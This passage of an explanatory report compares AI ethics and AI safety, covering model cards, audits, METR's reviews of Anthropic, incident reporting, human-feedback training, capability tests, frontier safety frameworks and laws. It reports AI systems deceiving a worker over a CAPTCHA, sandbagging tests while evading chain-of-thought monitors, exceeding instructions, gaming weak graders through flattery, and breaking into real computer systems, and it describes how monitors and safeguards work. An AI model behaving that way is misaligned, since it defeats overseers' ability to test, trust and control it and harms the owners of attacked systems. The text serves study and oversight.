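| Opaque models | Explanations that help people affected by a decision | Ways to monitor and control a model from its inner workings |
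| Poor benchmarks | Whether good scores go with fair outcomes | Whether tests reveal weaknesses, misuse or dangerous abilities |
| Human values | How to draw out the values of different groups | How a system can learn values from examples and feedback |
| Changing conditions | Whether a fair system stays fair | Whether a reliable system stays reliable |
| Training data | Where the data came from and who owns it | What a model memorises and how well it generalises |
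| Weak governance | Who is liable for harm | How to keep a system robust throughout its life |
| Misuse | Deepfakes and unethical commands to robots | Jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards |

Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. Only ethics papers paid much attention to racial disparities, facial recognition, software that manages workers, environmental damage, or how people can appeal automated decisions. They were also nearly the only ones to involve affected people in design. Safety papers contained almost all the work on self-improving systems, colluding agents, and models that develop their own goals during training, and most of the work that traces computations inside a model.

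The papers that engage with the other field mostly discuss values. Around a quarter to a third of the critical bridging papers deal with moral reasoning or with how a system learns what people want, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. A fifth of the disengaged papers work on making models robust against attack, but none of the 91 papers in the two high-engagement modes do. The two fields therefore rarely discuss engineering with each other.

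In the 163 papers in the rare modes, the analysis found 1,254 positions on particular risks and remedies. Only 17 rejected the risk or remedy outright, while 71% endorsed it and most of the rest accepted it with conditions. So even the papers that discuss the other field rarely dismiss a particular risk or remedy. A language model also did this coding, and this time nobody checked it against independent human judgement.

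### Whether to bring them together

The best reason to keep the fields apart is that they can check each other's conclusions independently, while a merged field might share blind spots. Ethics researchers have complained that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers, working on different tools, found that a probe meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true may only be detecting a word like "not". Their shared doubt about AI tests is more convincing because the two groups have different training and funders.

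If the two fields merged, one might also take over the other. Bo and colleagues asked researchers about IASEAI, a conference meant to bring the fields together, and one who works on governance said that "the safety groups have money and presence". Another interviewee thought the conference had not quite managed to bridge the fields that year. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging, accept that some disagreements are about values and that a healthy field should preserve them. A joint statement that hides such a disagreement would give policymakers less information than two separate statements.

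Independent findings are useful only if somebody compares them, and few papers do. Comparison matters most where one field's remedy causes the other's problem, because studying the two goals separately would miss the conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone.

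The most promising proposals are therefore narrow. In the version of their study published in IASEAI's proceedings in July 2026, Roytburg and Miller still call for unifying the two fields, but one of their original suggestions is a shared benchmark that tests whether a model both resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly. Researchers could build it without merging the fields or agreeing about extinction risk. It could expose a filter that stops more attacks only by refusing harmless requests written in a minority dialect.

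## Which accountability tools are used to oversee frontier models?

Developers of frontier models publish long documents about them, let some outsiders test them and report some of the accidents involving them. Accountability researchers worked out many of these practices for much simpler programs, such as face classifiers and hiring software. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when two fields work in parallel without engaging with each other, one may "rediscover" the other's tools without learning from them. The tools have also changed since they were applied to frontier models, partly because a general-purpose model has no single use to test it against and partly because its developer decides who may look inside it.

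### Model cards and datasheets

Engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female proportions only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, used this example to argue for testing AI models on different groups of people before anyone relies on them. They proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page "model card" with each model they release. It has nine sections:

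- **Model details:** who built the model, when and how, which version it is, and where to send questions.
- **Intended use:** what the model is for, who should use it, and which uses to avoid.
- **Factors:** the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that might affect how well it works.
- **Metrics:** how the developer measured performance, and with how much uncertainty.
- **Evaluation data:** what the developer tested the model on, and why.
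- **Training data:** the same details for the training data or, if these are secret, at least the mix of groups in it.
- **Quantitative analyses:** results for each factor alone and for factors in combination.
- **Ethical considerations:** possible harms, who might suffer them, and what the developer did about them.
- **Caveats and recommendations:** anything the tests left out.

Combined results matter because separate results for each trait can hide a problem, as *Gender Shades* had shown. In a failed 1976 lawsuit, black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many black people in its factories. But the secretaries were all white and the black factory workers were all men, so a black woman had no chance of either job.

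*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for data, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a datasheet's fields as motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The many researchers who reused ProPublica's COMPAS data could have learned from a datasheet that the data recorded new arrests, not new crimes.

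One of the first model cards covered a program that detects smiles in photographs. Mitchell and colleagues recommended it for uses such as finding the happy pictures in an album and warned against using it to judge emotions. They broke its errors down by age and gender. The program was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled other groups as smiling, and it missed more real smiles among men than among women. They acknowledged that the test photographs had no labels for skin type.

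Their other card compared the first and fifth versions of a program that rates how toxic an online comment is. The first did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth treated such words much more evenly. A card for the first version would therefore have misled anyone using the fifth.

Mitchell and colleagues knew that a model card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and they did not expect standard formats to prevent misleading cards any time soon. Many developers adopted the format anyway. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards on the Hugging Face platform and found that developers usually described the training but often left blank the sections on evaluation and limitations, which a person harmed by the model would need most.

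### From model card to system card

The longer document released with a frontier model is usually called a "system card". It focuses more on what the model might do than on whom it fails. For example, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic notes that its earlier system cards described two faults in its Claude models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

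Anthropic also publishes separate reports in which it argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. The misalignment chapter of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how far documentation has moved from the original cards.

| | Smile detector's model card, 2018 | Misalignment chapter, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One page | More than 60 pages |
| Main question | How often is the program wrong, and about whom? | Could the models cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions? |
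| Evidence | Error rates on labelled photographs | Tests for hidden abilities and bad behaviour, experience with earlier models, and safeguards |
| Results by group of people | By age and gender, alone and combined | No heading for them |
| Stated gaps | No labels for skin type | Models may be more capable than they seem, or recognise more often that they are being tested |

Error rates by age would belong in a system card, not in a chapter on catastrophe. The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic issued in 2025 included a test of stereotyping called BBQ. A BBQ question might describe a grandfather and grandson using a phone and ask which of them found it difficult, without giving enough information to tell. A model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype.

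BBQ measures a model's assumptions about old people, not how well it serves them. A model could score very well on BBQ and still give worse medical advice to people who write in a minority dialect. The original cards would have required developers to check for such differences in quality.

Developers have a partial excuse, because a chatbot is harder to test this way. Every photograph in the smile test had a right answer and showed a person, whereas people can ask a chatbot for anything and need not mention their age or race. But developers know which uses are common, and a company with the resources to write 60 pages on misalignment could also put the same medical questions to a model in several dialects.

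### Scoring companies on openness

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced a 0-to-100 score for how much a developer discloses about how it builds a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. The score is meant to let outsiders compare companies and follow them over time.

Ten developers averaged 37 points on the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), which relied on companies' reports about themselves, found an average of 58. This average probably overstates the industry's transparency, because only 14 of the 19 companies contacted supplied a report, and secretive companies had more reason to decline.

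The average then fell to 40, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies usually published results on their models' abilities and risks, but they said much less about their methods and involved few outsiders. A high test result means little if the test questions were also in the training data, and companies rarely disclosed whether they were.

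Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, ranked in the middle. The team suspects that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of ranking last but gain little by ranking first. It had always planned to revise its indicators as the technology changed, so the three averages do not measure exactly the same thing. They also reflect only how much companies disclosed, and an auditor would have to check whether the disclosures are true.

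### Inside and outside audits

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) designed a five-stage audit for a company to carry out on its own product before release. They took ideas from aerospace, medicine and finance, and described the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the product's purpose and who might suffer from it | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
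| Mapping | Work out who builds which part, interview them, and start a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the product team kept proper records | Checklist, model cards, datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the product fail, then rate each risk by likelihood and severity | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and decide what to fix | Repair plan, design history, final report |

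An imaginary consultancy with two clients illustrates the audit process. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit finds that it works badly for some groups, so the consultancy might retrain the program on more varied faces and leave the feature off unless a customer turns it on. The other client wants a program that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could end in a child's death, so the auditors may recommend cancelling the project.

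Internal auditors can see a great deal, but they work for the company they audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this makes independence difficult and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Outsiders are more independent but can see less.

| Type of audit | Who does it | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Employees | Staff, records, training data and unfinished models | They share the company's interests |
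| Contracted | Outsiders working by agreement with the company | Whatever the agreement allows | The company can limit access or publication |
| Adversarial | Journalists and academics working without the company's consent | Public records and the product's outputs | They usually arrive after release and may not find the cause |

*Gender Shades* and ProPublica's study of COMPAS were adversarial audits. Both needed only inputs, outputs and facts about people, and the companies could not stop them. Such audits work less well for a danger that might appear inside a company before release, when no outsider can use the model. Developers or their contractors therefore do most audits of frontier models for catastrophic risk.

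Some of Raji and colleagues' design remains in Anthropic's *Risk Report*, which sets out ways its models might cause a disaster and assesses each one. The reviewers have changed more. Raji and colleagues wanted independent experts and marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review because they might notice assumptions that engineers share. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's report includes a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment.

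### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The non-profit METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk, and the terms of these reviews have changed almost every time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a later report. In June, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model remotely on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did too well for these tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities, so METR had to rely partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

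The August *Risk Report*, which covered models up to 15 July 2026, raised Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". It argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were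 not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason a risk is rated low matters more than the rating itself. Risk kept low by good safeguards may stay low when the next model arrives, but if the risk is low because models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each improvement removes some of that protection.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. But Anthropic had already left some examples out of the public version of its own report, and those examples made Jurkovic and colleagues think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can learn that the omitted examples worried METR but cannot judge them.

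On 15 October Anthropic announced much wider access for METR. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported on a Japanese news site that six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it.

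The first results came out on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but they thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative for their conclusions about risk. The company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

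This reason is plausible because publishing such details might speed up the race that safety researchers fear. Withholding them also benefits a company that wants to keep its lead. METR learned much more in November than in October, but the public had to take more of METR's reasoning on trust.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that trust in METR is misplaced. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work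 inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

METR's blunt October review shows that these ties do not prevent criticism. The objection about authority is harder to answer because METR, unlike Bovens's forum, can question and judge Anthropic only while the company agrees to it.

The evaluators also have no established rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests are hard to interpret because training may have taught the model to do well on the tests. An accountant can compare a company's books with accounting standards, but METR has to decide both what counts as good evidence and whether Anthropic has it. Other researchers could help develop standards if they could see the evidence, so secrecy does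 more damage here than in a financial audit.

### Reporting accidents

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects reports of harm from AI, mostly from the news, so that developers can learn from one another's mistakes. That approach suits harms such as wrongful arrests and car crashes, which have victims or witnesses, but when something goes wrong inside a developer's test environment, the developer may be the only one who knows about it.

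On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. It had asked the models to attack what it told them was a simulation, but a mistake in an outside partner's test setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explains that this search missed some records, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the missing records only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

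METR's request for records led to the discovery of the fourth incident, though METR did not discover it itself. An outside audit can therefore be useful before the auditors have read anything, because staff have to recheck what they assumed was complete.

A report also has to identify the cause correctly. According to criticisms summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The company later retreated from that letter, and its August account blamed both poor security and the models' behaviour. An engineer who accepted the first explanation would fix the test setup but not the model.

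Companies sometimes report failures that outsiders could hardly have found. The *Risk Report* revealed that filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons were off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned of this about four months after it ended.

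Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. If a model breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident may not count, even though safety engineers usually learn a great deal from near misses.

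### Bounties and protection for outside testers

Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws. In 2021 Twitter's ethics team, which Musk later dismissed, offered a bounty for finding bias. The winner showed that Twitter's photo-cropping program favoured slim, young, light-skinned faces.

Frontier developers have mostly returned to bounties for security flaws. In 2024, for example, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on many subjects. A tester who found that the same safeguards wrongly blocked one group's harmless questions would not have qualified. Testers find real weaknesses through these bounties, but the company decides in advance which kinds it will pay for.

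Uninvited testers also face legal risks. Many companies' terms of use forbid trying to defeat their safeguards, so a researcher who reports a dangerous flaw may lose an account or face a lawsuit. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", a promise by developers not to punish good-faith research. HackerOne, a firm that runs bug bounties, published a standard promise of this kind for AI in January 2026, but companies can choose whether to adopt it. Adversarial audits of frontier models therefore still depend largely on the companies' goodwill.

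### New York City's hiring law

Making audits compulsory does not guarantee that they happen. New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools for choosing among applicants to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tools ten business days before using them (*Pramana*, 2026).

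For the 2024 study "Null Compliance", Lucas Wright and colleagues checked how well this worked by having 155 students look at the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and only 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

The other employers may have been complying with the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An employer who decides that a recruiter still makes the real choice can lawfully publish nothing, and an outsider cannot distinguish this from a violation. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported fairly even results, perhaps because employers with worse results had concluded that the law did not apply to them.

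The audits themselves can also miss discrimination. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, and American regulators often treat a result below 0.8 as a warning sign. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance lets auditors merge data from different jobs and even different employers. Suppose that a company uses one tool to fill two kinds of job:

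| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.8 |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.0 |

The merged figures look equal, although a woman who applies for an office job is half as likely as a man to get it.

The rules also leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) found further problems with data reliability and the range of groups covered. They run a firm that sells such audits, so they have an interest in better rules but also first-hand experience of the current ones.

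New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, and its hotline staff misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls. Few applicants would have known to call, because an employer who decides that the law does not apply has no duty under it to tell them that a program scored them.

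## Which AI safety tools are used to oversee frontier models?

Safety research gave frontier developers methods for training models on people's judgements and for testing whether models have abilities that could cause a disaster. Developers combine these with older methods from engineering and computer security, and since 2025 lawmakers have written parts of this combined approach into law.

### Learning from human feedback

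Safety researchers had long argued that nobody can write down a complete goal for a capable machine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, offered a partial solution. People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define, so a person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour.

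OpenAI later adapted the method to language models, in four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several new answers to each question, and people rank them from best to worst.
3. Engineers use the rankings to train a second program, called a reward model, which can give any answer a score.
4. The language model answers many more questions. The reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

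The third step turns rankings into numbers. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with this probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A one-point lead for A raises it to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score answers in place of people, who could never read all the answers the last step requires. It is one response to the oversight problem "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had described a year before the backflip.

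During training, a model may learn to produce strange text that the reward model rates too highly. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers become less like those it gave before this final stage of training. The penalty doesn't help much when the human judges are fooled. In one early experiment, a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Chatbots can similarly win approval through flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that agreed with users too readily, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed.

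### Whose judgements the models learn

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the method to make GPT-3 more useful to OpenAI's customers. People preferred answers from a small model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When told to be respectful, the new models wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but they did no better on two tests of social bias. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released later that year, in nearly the same way.

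About 40 contractors ranked the answers. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI chose them partly because they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, and the researchers also wrote the contractors' instructions. The questions came largely from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged all this and did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of values for everyone.

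In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls. Models trained on human feedback tended to match the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people more closely than models without such training did. Anthropic has since replaced many of the human rankings of answers used in training with a model's own judgements, based on a written list of principles. The list makes it easier to see which values the company wanted, but somebody still has to choose the principles.

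Companies still rely heavily on human feedback to make chatbots polite and useful. It works less well as a guarantee of safety, because raters can approve an answer that is wrong or that conceals what the model did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes efforts to improve its reward models so that they detect unsafe behaviour and stop rewarding models for exploiting weak graders.

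### Testing for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something seriously harmful, even if it would normally refuse. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center test GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could copy itself to other computers, acquire money and avoid being shut down. It could not do so effectively, but with some help it got a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight.

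Testers try to bring out a model's full ability. They give it suitable tools and enough time, and may turn off its refusals, since a criminal might find a way around them. If the model breaks into a well-protected computer, it clearly has that ability. But even with this preparation, a failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it poor tools or it may have held back.

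Deliberately underperforming in this way is called "sandbagging", and it has become harder to catch. Developers often monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which staff told the model to hide what it was doing. They still weaken any claim that a model is safe because it performed poorly on a test.

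### From threshold to safeguard

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul the following May, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Four more companies joined later. METR counted twelve published policies at the time of its review.

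OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. The company may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

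At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions, but none of these people work for the public.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI applied the framework to Astra, then an unreleased model. Early tests were inconclusive, and OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability". This is a sensible way to treat inconclusive results, because it places the burden of proof on anyone claiming the model is harmless. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

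As part of the new safeguards, engineers isolated risky workloads from the internet and encrypted saved copies of the model. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every word or fragment it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

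Some of these measures came only after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved in the attack and later became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, so the models responsible must have been below that level. A threshold can therefore help a company decide when to add protection and still leave it exposed to models below the threshold. Before the attack, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and testing in which its models used tools.

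### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the stricter safeguards in place. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release, and the company confirmed it the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports the explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

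GPT-6 reached a capability threshold, which OpenAI could address by adding safeguards, whereas GPT-6.1 fell short on alignment: it behaved badly with the abilities it had. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework do not directly cover that problem. OpenAI had written in August that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and it had also added alignment tests that could block a model from internal use. OpenAI therefore seems to have shelved GPT-6.1 more because of these newer standards than because of the published thresholds.

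| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | What outsiders had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Treat Astra as possibly Critical | The published threshold and OpenAI's summary of its tests |
| 18 August | Disclose a two-week pause in some training | OpenAI's own account |
| 3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra | A system card, and a model they could test |
| 28 September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Jain's description of its faults |

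Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 did not appear in October, but they could not repeat the tests or find out how far the model had fallen short, because a developer normally publishes a system card only when it releases a model. They also could not tell from Jain's statement whether the advisory group had recommended the decision or whether anyone had argued against it.

Shelving a finished model is expensive, so it is better evidence of commitment than a promise. But OpenAI was also under pressure. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had entered government websites without permission. Its president was expected at a White House meeting on AI the next day. Good motives or political ones would have led to the same announcement. OpenAI released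 a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Outside testing can add to a developer's own findings, as it did for the earlier GPT-6. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 stayed within its authorised tasks better than its predecessor and drew about half as many serious warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install.

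Both findings could be true, since a model may behave well in everyday coding and badly in a particular kind of security exercise. A reader with only OpenAI's figures would not have known to ask about the difference. Few outsiders could run a similar check on GPT-6.1.

### Safety cases and red teams

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Unlike a framework, which sets rules in advance, a safety case has to persuade a sceptical reader that a particular system is safe enough.

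*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides the document into four parts. A developer who wanted to show that a chatbot could not help a beginner make a biological weapon might fill them in like this:

- **Objective:** the chatbot must not make a beginner meaningfully more likely to succeed.
- **Argument:** it lacks the practical knowledge that a beginner would need.
- **Evidence:** beginners who used it in a trial did no better than beginners with a search engine.
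- **Scope:** the case covers this version, on the company's own website, without specialist tools.

The argument fails once a new version improves beginners' results. The developer must then show that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Both are harder to prove than a lack of ability. METR judged a similar argument when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

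The safety case originated outside both movements. Britain began to require one for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, and nuclear and aviation engineers use them too. These industries have also seen safety cases fail. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, largely because its writers had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

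Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, is also older than both fields. The name comes from Cold War exercises in which a "red" team played the Soviet side, and computer security specialists later used the technique on their own networks. Safety researchers use it to look for dangerous abilities and ways round safeguards. Accountability researchers have adopted it too. In 2023 Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the Twitter ethics team that Musk dismissed, helped organise an event in Las Vegas where more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots produce false, biased or otherwise harmful answers.

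Frontier developers do not yet write safety cases to the standard of those industries. On the day it confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1, OpenAI said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they are unlikely to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power soon, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

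### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf assessed safety-critical systems, including nuclear plants, before joining the AI Now Institute. She thinks AI safety researchers and companies have replaced a mature discipline with something weaker. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which she wrote with Sarah Myers West, calls this "safety revisionism," in which familiar words such as "safety" take on vaguer meanings and lower standards.

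In established risk assessment, engineers first define what the system is for and the conditions it will operate in. They then list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each failure is, and compare the result with a limit on acceptable risk, which they cannot choose to suit the product. In civil aviation, for example, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

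Frontier frameworks start with what a model can do. They seldom specify what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, and OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves the company to decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that the public should decide how much danger to human life is acceptable, and object that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over that decision. They also worry that talk of an arms race and of extinction persuades governments to accept unreliable models in military systems.

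Defenders of the newer methods reply that the older ones assume a system with a defined use. An engineer can list the ways a brake might fail because its purpose is known. A frontier model may write poetry for one customer and control software for another, and its developer can't list every use in advance. Unlike a brake, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Gebru and Torres had argued from the same lack of a defined use that nobody could properly test an AGI.

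The reply is convincing for a model still in the laboratory. Its developer needs to know whether it could break out or help someone make a weapon, whatever its intended use, and no record of past failures gives a reliable probability of either. But the argument is much weaker once someone uses the model for a specific task. A hospital that wants it to sort patients by urgency can define the use and the acceptable error rate, and can refuse to buy it if the developer has no evidence for that setting.

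The older methods can still be partly applied to general-purpose models. In 2022, Khlaaf and several OpenAI researchers published a hazard analysis of Codex, an early model for writing code. They adapted the usual steps to a product with many possible uses and considered harms ranging from insecure code to effects on jobs. The analysis was a first attempt and gave no failure rate like the one for airliners, but it shows that companies could have started from established practice, though capability thresholds would still have been a useful addition.

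### What the laws took from each field

SB 53, the Californian law that requires incident reports, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

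The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of all general-purpose models and stricter duties on the makers of the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and a company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

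The duties in these laws come from both movements and from older practice.

| Duty | Where it applies | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds for catastrophic risk and describe the safeguards | California, New York, EU code | AI safety's frontier frameworks |
| Assess models for dangerous abilities | California, New York, EU code | AI safety's evaluations |
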